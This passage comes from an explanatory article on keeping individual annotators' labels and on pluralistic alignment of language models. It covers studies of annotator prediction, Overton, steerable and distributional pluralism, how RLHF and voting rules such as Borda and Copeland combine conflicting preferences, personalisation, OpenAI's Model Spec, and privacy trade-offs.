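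Lo and colleagues write that demographic information consistently helped these models, but their figures are more mixed. Traits improved the score in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three. Past labels beat traits in six of the eight. The largest exception is Llama on the Brexit tweets, where past labels sharply reduced the score, but that dataset has only six annotators. The researchers also fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa. Traits raised its score on DICES from 0.340 to 0.400 and lowered it on EPIC from 0.555 to 0.542.

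These results make it risky to infer minority annotators' opinions from their demographics. A developer who tells a model that a user is a young Indian woman may get a stereotype instead of her opinion. A few of her own labels would usually be a better guide, but she has to provide them and the developer has to store them under her name or an ID number. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting such data can burden minority groups and endanger their privacy, with no guarantee of better service in return.

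### Whether keeping the labels helps prediction

Keeping each annotator's labels may be justified as a record of what people think, even if no model can use them well. But Basile and his collaborators also want models to learn from these labels. The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which he helped to organise, tested how well current methods do this. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. They could predict the share of annotators who would choose each label, the label each annotator would choose, or both.

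One dataset was MultiPICo, an irony collection in nine languages that Basile also worked on, with 94,342 labels from 506 annotators. A baseline that always gave the most frequent label mispredicted individual annotators' labels 31.6 percent of the time. The winning system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time and was the only one to do significantly better than the baseline. But most teams beat the baseline at predicting the overall split of labels. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made individuals harder to predict.

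Predicting individual annotators' labels worked far better on two smaller datasets, where the same four annotators had labelled everything. On the entailment items from VariErr, the error rate fell from 34.5 percent for the baseline to 12.4 percent for the best system. The leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, so the improvement didn't come from the labels alone. Examples of each annotator's previous labels improved the overall winner's predictions a lot, while demographics barely helped. *Beyond Demographics* found much the same. Every annotator in the competition's test sets had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the labels of new annotators.

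Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing All Sides*, compared aggregated labels with annotators' separate labels in five datasets, three in English, one in Arabic and one in Italian. They used four open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. They prompted the models to give a single yes-or-no label, a list of labels for the individual annotators, or a probability for each answer. They measured how far the models' probabilities were from the split among annotators with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

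Single labels gave the best match on all three English datasets, even one on which annotators were unanimous only 42 percent of the time. Their divergences ranged from 0.14 to 0.19 when the prompt contained no examples. Soft labels were best in Arabic, with or without examples. In Italian, soft labels were best without examples, but lists of individual labels did better with examples.

The English results, which appear to favor aggregation, mostly compare ways to get a model's estimate of disagreement. Muscato and colleagues scored a yes-or-no answer by the probability the model gave it, so a model that is 70 percent confident in "yes" can match a seven-to-three vote without ever stating the split. The comparison doesn't show that researchers should discard minority labels before training. The experiment also used only one dataset each in Arabic and Italian, so it can't separate the effect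 of language from that of the task or the annotators.

These averages don't show which people the models predict badly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, examined this with 46 English datasets and 15 algorithms, including simple averages as baselines. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people gave a different label to the same text. They then compared this rate with the algorithms' error on the annotator's remaining labels, measured as the squared error divided by the square of the rating range.

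Error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 1 to 5, that adds about 0.4 to the mean squared error. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference. People with unusual opinions therefore can't count on getting better predictions by labeling more texts, although the study is correlational and didn't vary the amount of data from each person.

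Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that current methods tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions. If so, a dataset can preserve a minority's labels and still produce a model that serves the minority worse. But careless annotators would produce the same pattern, because someone who clicks at random often disagrees with others and no algorithm can predict their choices. The researchers assume that the original datasets record people's real judgments, and they had no repeated labels to check this. They also suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This would help if the disagreement came from confusion, but if it came from differing beliefs, the guidelines would improve the scores by removing the opinions that perspectivists want to keep. Asking the most unusual annotators to label some of the texts again would help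 show whether they were confused or held different beliefs.

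## How a language model should treat conflicting preferences

Keeping every label in a dataset doesn't determine what a chatbot should say. Suppose a city's residents disagree about whether to expand its car-free streets, and a developer knows exactly who thinks what. A model trained on this data could explain all the residents' positions, argue for the view of whoever is asking, or give each answer as often as residents do. Basile's case for keeping the labels is compatible with any of these. Choosing between them is a matter for pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, separates pluralistic alignment from perspectivist work for this reason.

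### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic behaviour. The October 2026 survey illustrates them with the car-free streets example, using three invented positions: expand broadly (50 percent of residents), expand with exemptions (30 percent) and keep current access (20 percent).

An Overton-pluralistic model would present all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers can add restrictions, for example for safety. They need a list of the reasonable positions on each question, so they must ask enough people to find the less common ones.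 A majority label can't provide this list because it records only one position. The model may also create false balance by giving a poorly supported view as much space as a well supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, which would require developers to have the percentages too.

A steerably pluralistic model adopts a viewpoint on request. If a user asks it to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, it should follow that priority consistently and might recommend exemptions for disabled drivers. A changed answer may only reflect a stereotype, so developers need to test the model against judgments from people who hold the viewpoint. This requires knowing something about each annotator.

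A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If a researcher asked it 1,000 times to pick one position, it would choose broad expansion about 500 times. To estimate the percentages, developers need a representative survey of that population, which can be anonymous. RLHF could produce such a model in theory, as in the earlier seven-to-three example with β = 1, but the usual settings exaggerate the majority's share. Such a model suits simulated opinion polls better than advice, because a resident who asks once gets one position at random. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general chatbot has no obvious target population.

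A model can match the population as a whole and still misrepresent every group in it. Suppose a city has two districts of equal size, and 80 percent of people in the first and 20 percent in the second want more car-free streets. A model that reverses these figures gets the citywide total of 50 percent right but is wrong by 60 points in each district. Developers can detect this error only if they know which district each respondent lives in.

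Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 specify both a form of pluralism and a group of real people to test it against. Only four of these concern Overton pluralism, in which a model is meant to present all reasonable views, and none of the four tests it separately by country or subgroup. So there is little evidence on whether such a model includes views that minorities would recognise as their own.

### Training on conflicting ratings

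In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what standard training does with conflicting ratings, without building any of these three kinds of model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings on five-point scales. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85 percent of cases.

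Some of the differences were between demographic groups. In the researchers' regression, men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group.

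Ali and colleagues then tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings. They used direct preference optimisation with an equal number of ratings from each group, and scored the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

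These results don't show that tuning on White participants' ratings makes a better model for everyone. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models by a single standard of emotional awareness. Black participants had judged the original responses differently from White participants, and they might also have scored the tuned models differently from GPT-4o-mini.

In another experiment, the researchers compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table gives the change in toxicity relative to the untuned models.

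| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Averaging did about as well, even though, like majority voting, it reduces several people's ratings to one. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting than for strong perspectivism. If three people give ratings of 2, 2 and 5, the majority label is 2 and the average is 3, so the third person's strong reaction still affects the average. Using only unanimous ratings probably did poorly in part because people rarely agreed completely, which left little data.

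Other design choices also affected the results. When Ali and colleagues converted the five-point ratings to a yes-or-no scale, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, but a reinforcement learning method called GRPO reduced it by only 0.020. The difference between the two methods is larger than the difference between majority voting and keeping every rating.

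Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety, but lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean that minorities are better represented. Suppose most people find a joke toxic and a minority finds it harmless. A model that stops telling the joke becomes less toxic but moves away from the minority's view. If the minority had been the offended group, the same change would have moved the model toward their view. The toxicity score would fall in both cases. A direct test would ask the outvoted participants to rate the new responses. This study instead relied on GPT-4o-mini, whose scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85 percent of the time.

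### Choosing a voting rule

If everyone is to get the same answer, a developer needs some way to combine their preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that anyone who trains a standard reward model is already using something close to a voting rule. Given unlimited votes, and a reward model that is free to assign any score to any response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score:

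Borda(y) = average of P(y preferred to y′) over the alternatives y′

Here P is the share of annotators who prefer response y to an alternative y′. Suppose six of ten annotators rank broad expansion first, exemptions second and current access third. The other four rank exemptions first, current access second and broad expansion third.

| Answer | Against broad expansion | Against exemptions | Against current access | Borda score | Majority contests won |
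|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Expand with exemptions | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Keep current access | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

If the developer trains on all the votes (the Borda rule), "expand with exemptions" gets the highest reward. If the developer first reduces each comparison to a majority label, only the number of comparisons won matters (the Copeland rule), and "expand broadly" wins. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems have used majority labels. In this example, using them changes the winner from an answer that everyone ranks first or second to one that four in ten rank last. This doesn't prove that Borda is fairer, because six in ten prefer broad expansion to the compromise. Critics also say that Borda favours bland answers.

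Borda scores also depend on which responses the annotators see, and language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose annotators see four nearly identical versions of "expand broadly" and have no overall preference among them. Each version has a Borda score of 0.54, while "expand with exemptions" falls to 0.52 and loses, although no one has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

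A rule called maximal lotteries chooses the probability of each response so that, on average, no other mix would win a majority comparison against it. This helps when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because the model can vary its answer. Halpern and colleagues report that, if annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this rule has essentially the best worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction that anonymous comparisons allow. But the streets example has no cycle, so the rule always chooses broad expansion and never gives four in ten annotators the answer they prefer.

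A developer could instead give more weight to people who would be badly served. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule called Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits, ranks the first answer higher (2 × 2 = 4, against 3 × 1 = 3). Developers can't apply such a rule if each annotator makes only one comparison. Under some simplifying assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough, as long as the developer knows both came from the same person.

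### Adapting to each user

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training for an average user produces a model that suits nobody particularly well. Developers could instead put a user's past conversations in the prompt, store a profile, or train a small set of extra parameters for each user. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised tasks. These gains are evidence of a better fit to individuals, but as the October 2026 survey points out, predicting one person's preferences well doesn't show that a system represents the disagreement in a population.

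A personalised assistant could give a city planner detailed traffic data and tell a wheelchair user about exemptions first. Gârbacea considers it clearly appropriate to adapt style, tone and level of detail, but thinks value-laden subjects need safeguards, including user control. Facts, safety-critical information and limits on content that harms others should be the same for everyone. Gârbacea answers the worry that nobody could audit billions of different models by arguing that these shared rules would still provide a common standard.

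Even with personalisation, people have to make some decisions collectively, including where to set the limits. Gârbacea wants a transparent process that people can contest, but it also needs a way to resolve disagreement. If the city asked an AI system to recommend a street plan, the system would have to choose one for everyone.

### Principles written by the developer

Developers can also write down how a model should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, app developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct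 the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about users who might change their minds on reflection. The model can point out consequences they have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as their actual decision. For the car-free streets, this seems closest to steerable pluralism, since the model would help each resident develop their own position within limits set by OpenAI. None of the five values is a rule for combining the preferences of people who disagree.

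Written principles are easier for the public to examine than the trade-offs inside a reward model, but people can agree on a principle and still interpret it differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions for AI systems written by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Truthfulness appeared in 49 percent of the responses, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter. Some people who wanted truthfulness asked for sources, others for expert opinion and others for unpopular views. Identifying the values also required judgment, and two people working independently reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.49. Many respondents also distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction annotators can't express by choosing the better of two responses.

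Annotators' preferences remain important in practice. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, though companies disclose little about their training. They add that pluralistic methods have not yet reached widely available models. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces some human labels with the judgments of an AI model guided by written principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one version of Constitutional AI with more public participation, and it involved only US citizens.

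A written principle has no effect unless training makes the model follow it. In earlier tests, OpenAI measured compliance with its Model Spec at 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures measure agreement with OpenAI's rules, which may differ from what users want. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the October version of the Model Spec and is exploring new training methods.

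### Harmful views, filter bubbles and privacy

A common objection to pluralistic alignment is that some minority views are harmful. Majority views can be harmful too, and Sorensen and colleagues note that the more popular a harmful opinion was, the more often a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat it. They suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers and refusing to steer it towards viewpoints such as hate speech. Under this rule, a model wouldn't encourage drivers to run over cyclists, no matter how many residents approved. The rule is harder to apply to views that some people consider hateful and others consider ordinary politics, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of permitted viewpoints can be subjective or arbitrary.

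Personalisation could also reinforce a user's mistakes. A shopkeeper convinced that car-free streets always ruin local businesses might get an assistant that keeps finding arguments for that belief. Gârbacea replies that facts should stay the same for everyone and that systems should expose users to other viewpoints, which many users want. Gârbacea also cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question, so a shared model can narrow opinion too. The proposed safeguards are hardest to apply where facts and values are mixed, as in deciding whether to make a street car-free, which depends on both the factual effect on shop revenue and a judgment about how much lost revenue is acceptable.

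Steering a model by demographic group risks stereotyping, especially since background predicts individual labels only weakly. The October 2026 survey recommends using demographic categories to define and check a population, without assuming that its members share a viewpoint. Smaller categories may be more accurate, but each contains fewer respondents, so the estimates become less certain. Users can avoid some of these problems by stating a priority directly, since a request to prioritise step-free access gives the model more information than a request to answer as a disabled person would.

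Privacy is harder to reconcile with keeping every label. Gârbacea warns that systems can infer users' political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences. A long record of an annotator's choices could be just as revealing, even under an ID number. Gârbacea recommends collecting less data and using techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. That limit also makes it harder for a model to learn a view that only a few annotators hold. Given the result about two comparisons per annotator, developers could compromise by giving annotators a new random code after every second label, but they would lose the longer records that helped models predict individual annotators' choices.
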